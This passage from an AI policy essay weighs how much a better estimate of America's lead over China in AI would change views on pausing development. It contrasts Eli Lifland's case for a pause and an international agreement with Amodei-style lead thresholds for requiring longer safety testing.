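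In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate the agreement.

A better estimate of the lead would change few of these positions. Lifland considers both five months and ten far too short, and someone who thinks every month counts wouldn't give up any of a lead of either length. In terms of the race model, they disagree less about the lead, Δ, than about e, which measures how bad losing to China would be compared with an AI disaster, and intelligence about Chinese models can't settle that disagreement.

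The size of the lead matters most to people like Amodei, who would use it to decide how much to slow down. They could make their position testable by choosing a threshold in advance. A government might require longer safety tests as long as there was at least a 90% chance that the lead between unreleased models was more than four months. Officials who can't name a lead that would change this decision have no use for a better estimate when making it.
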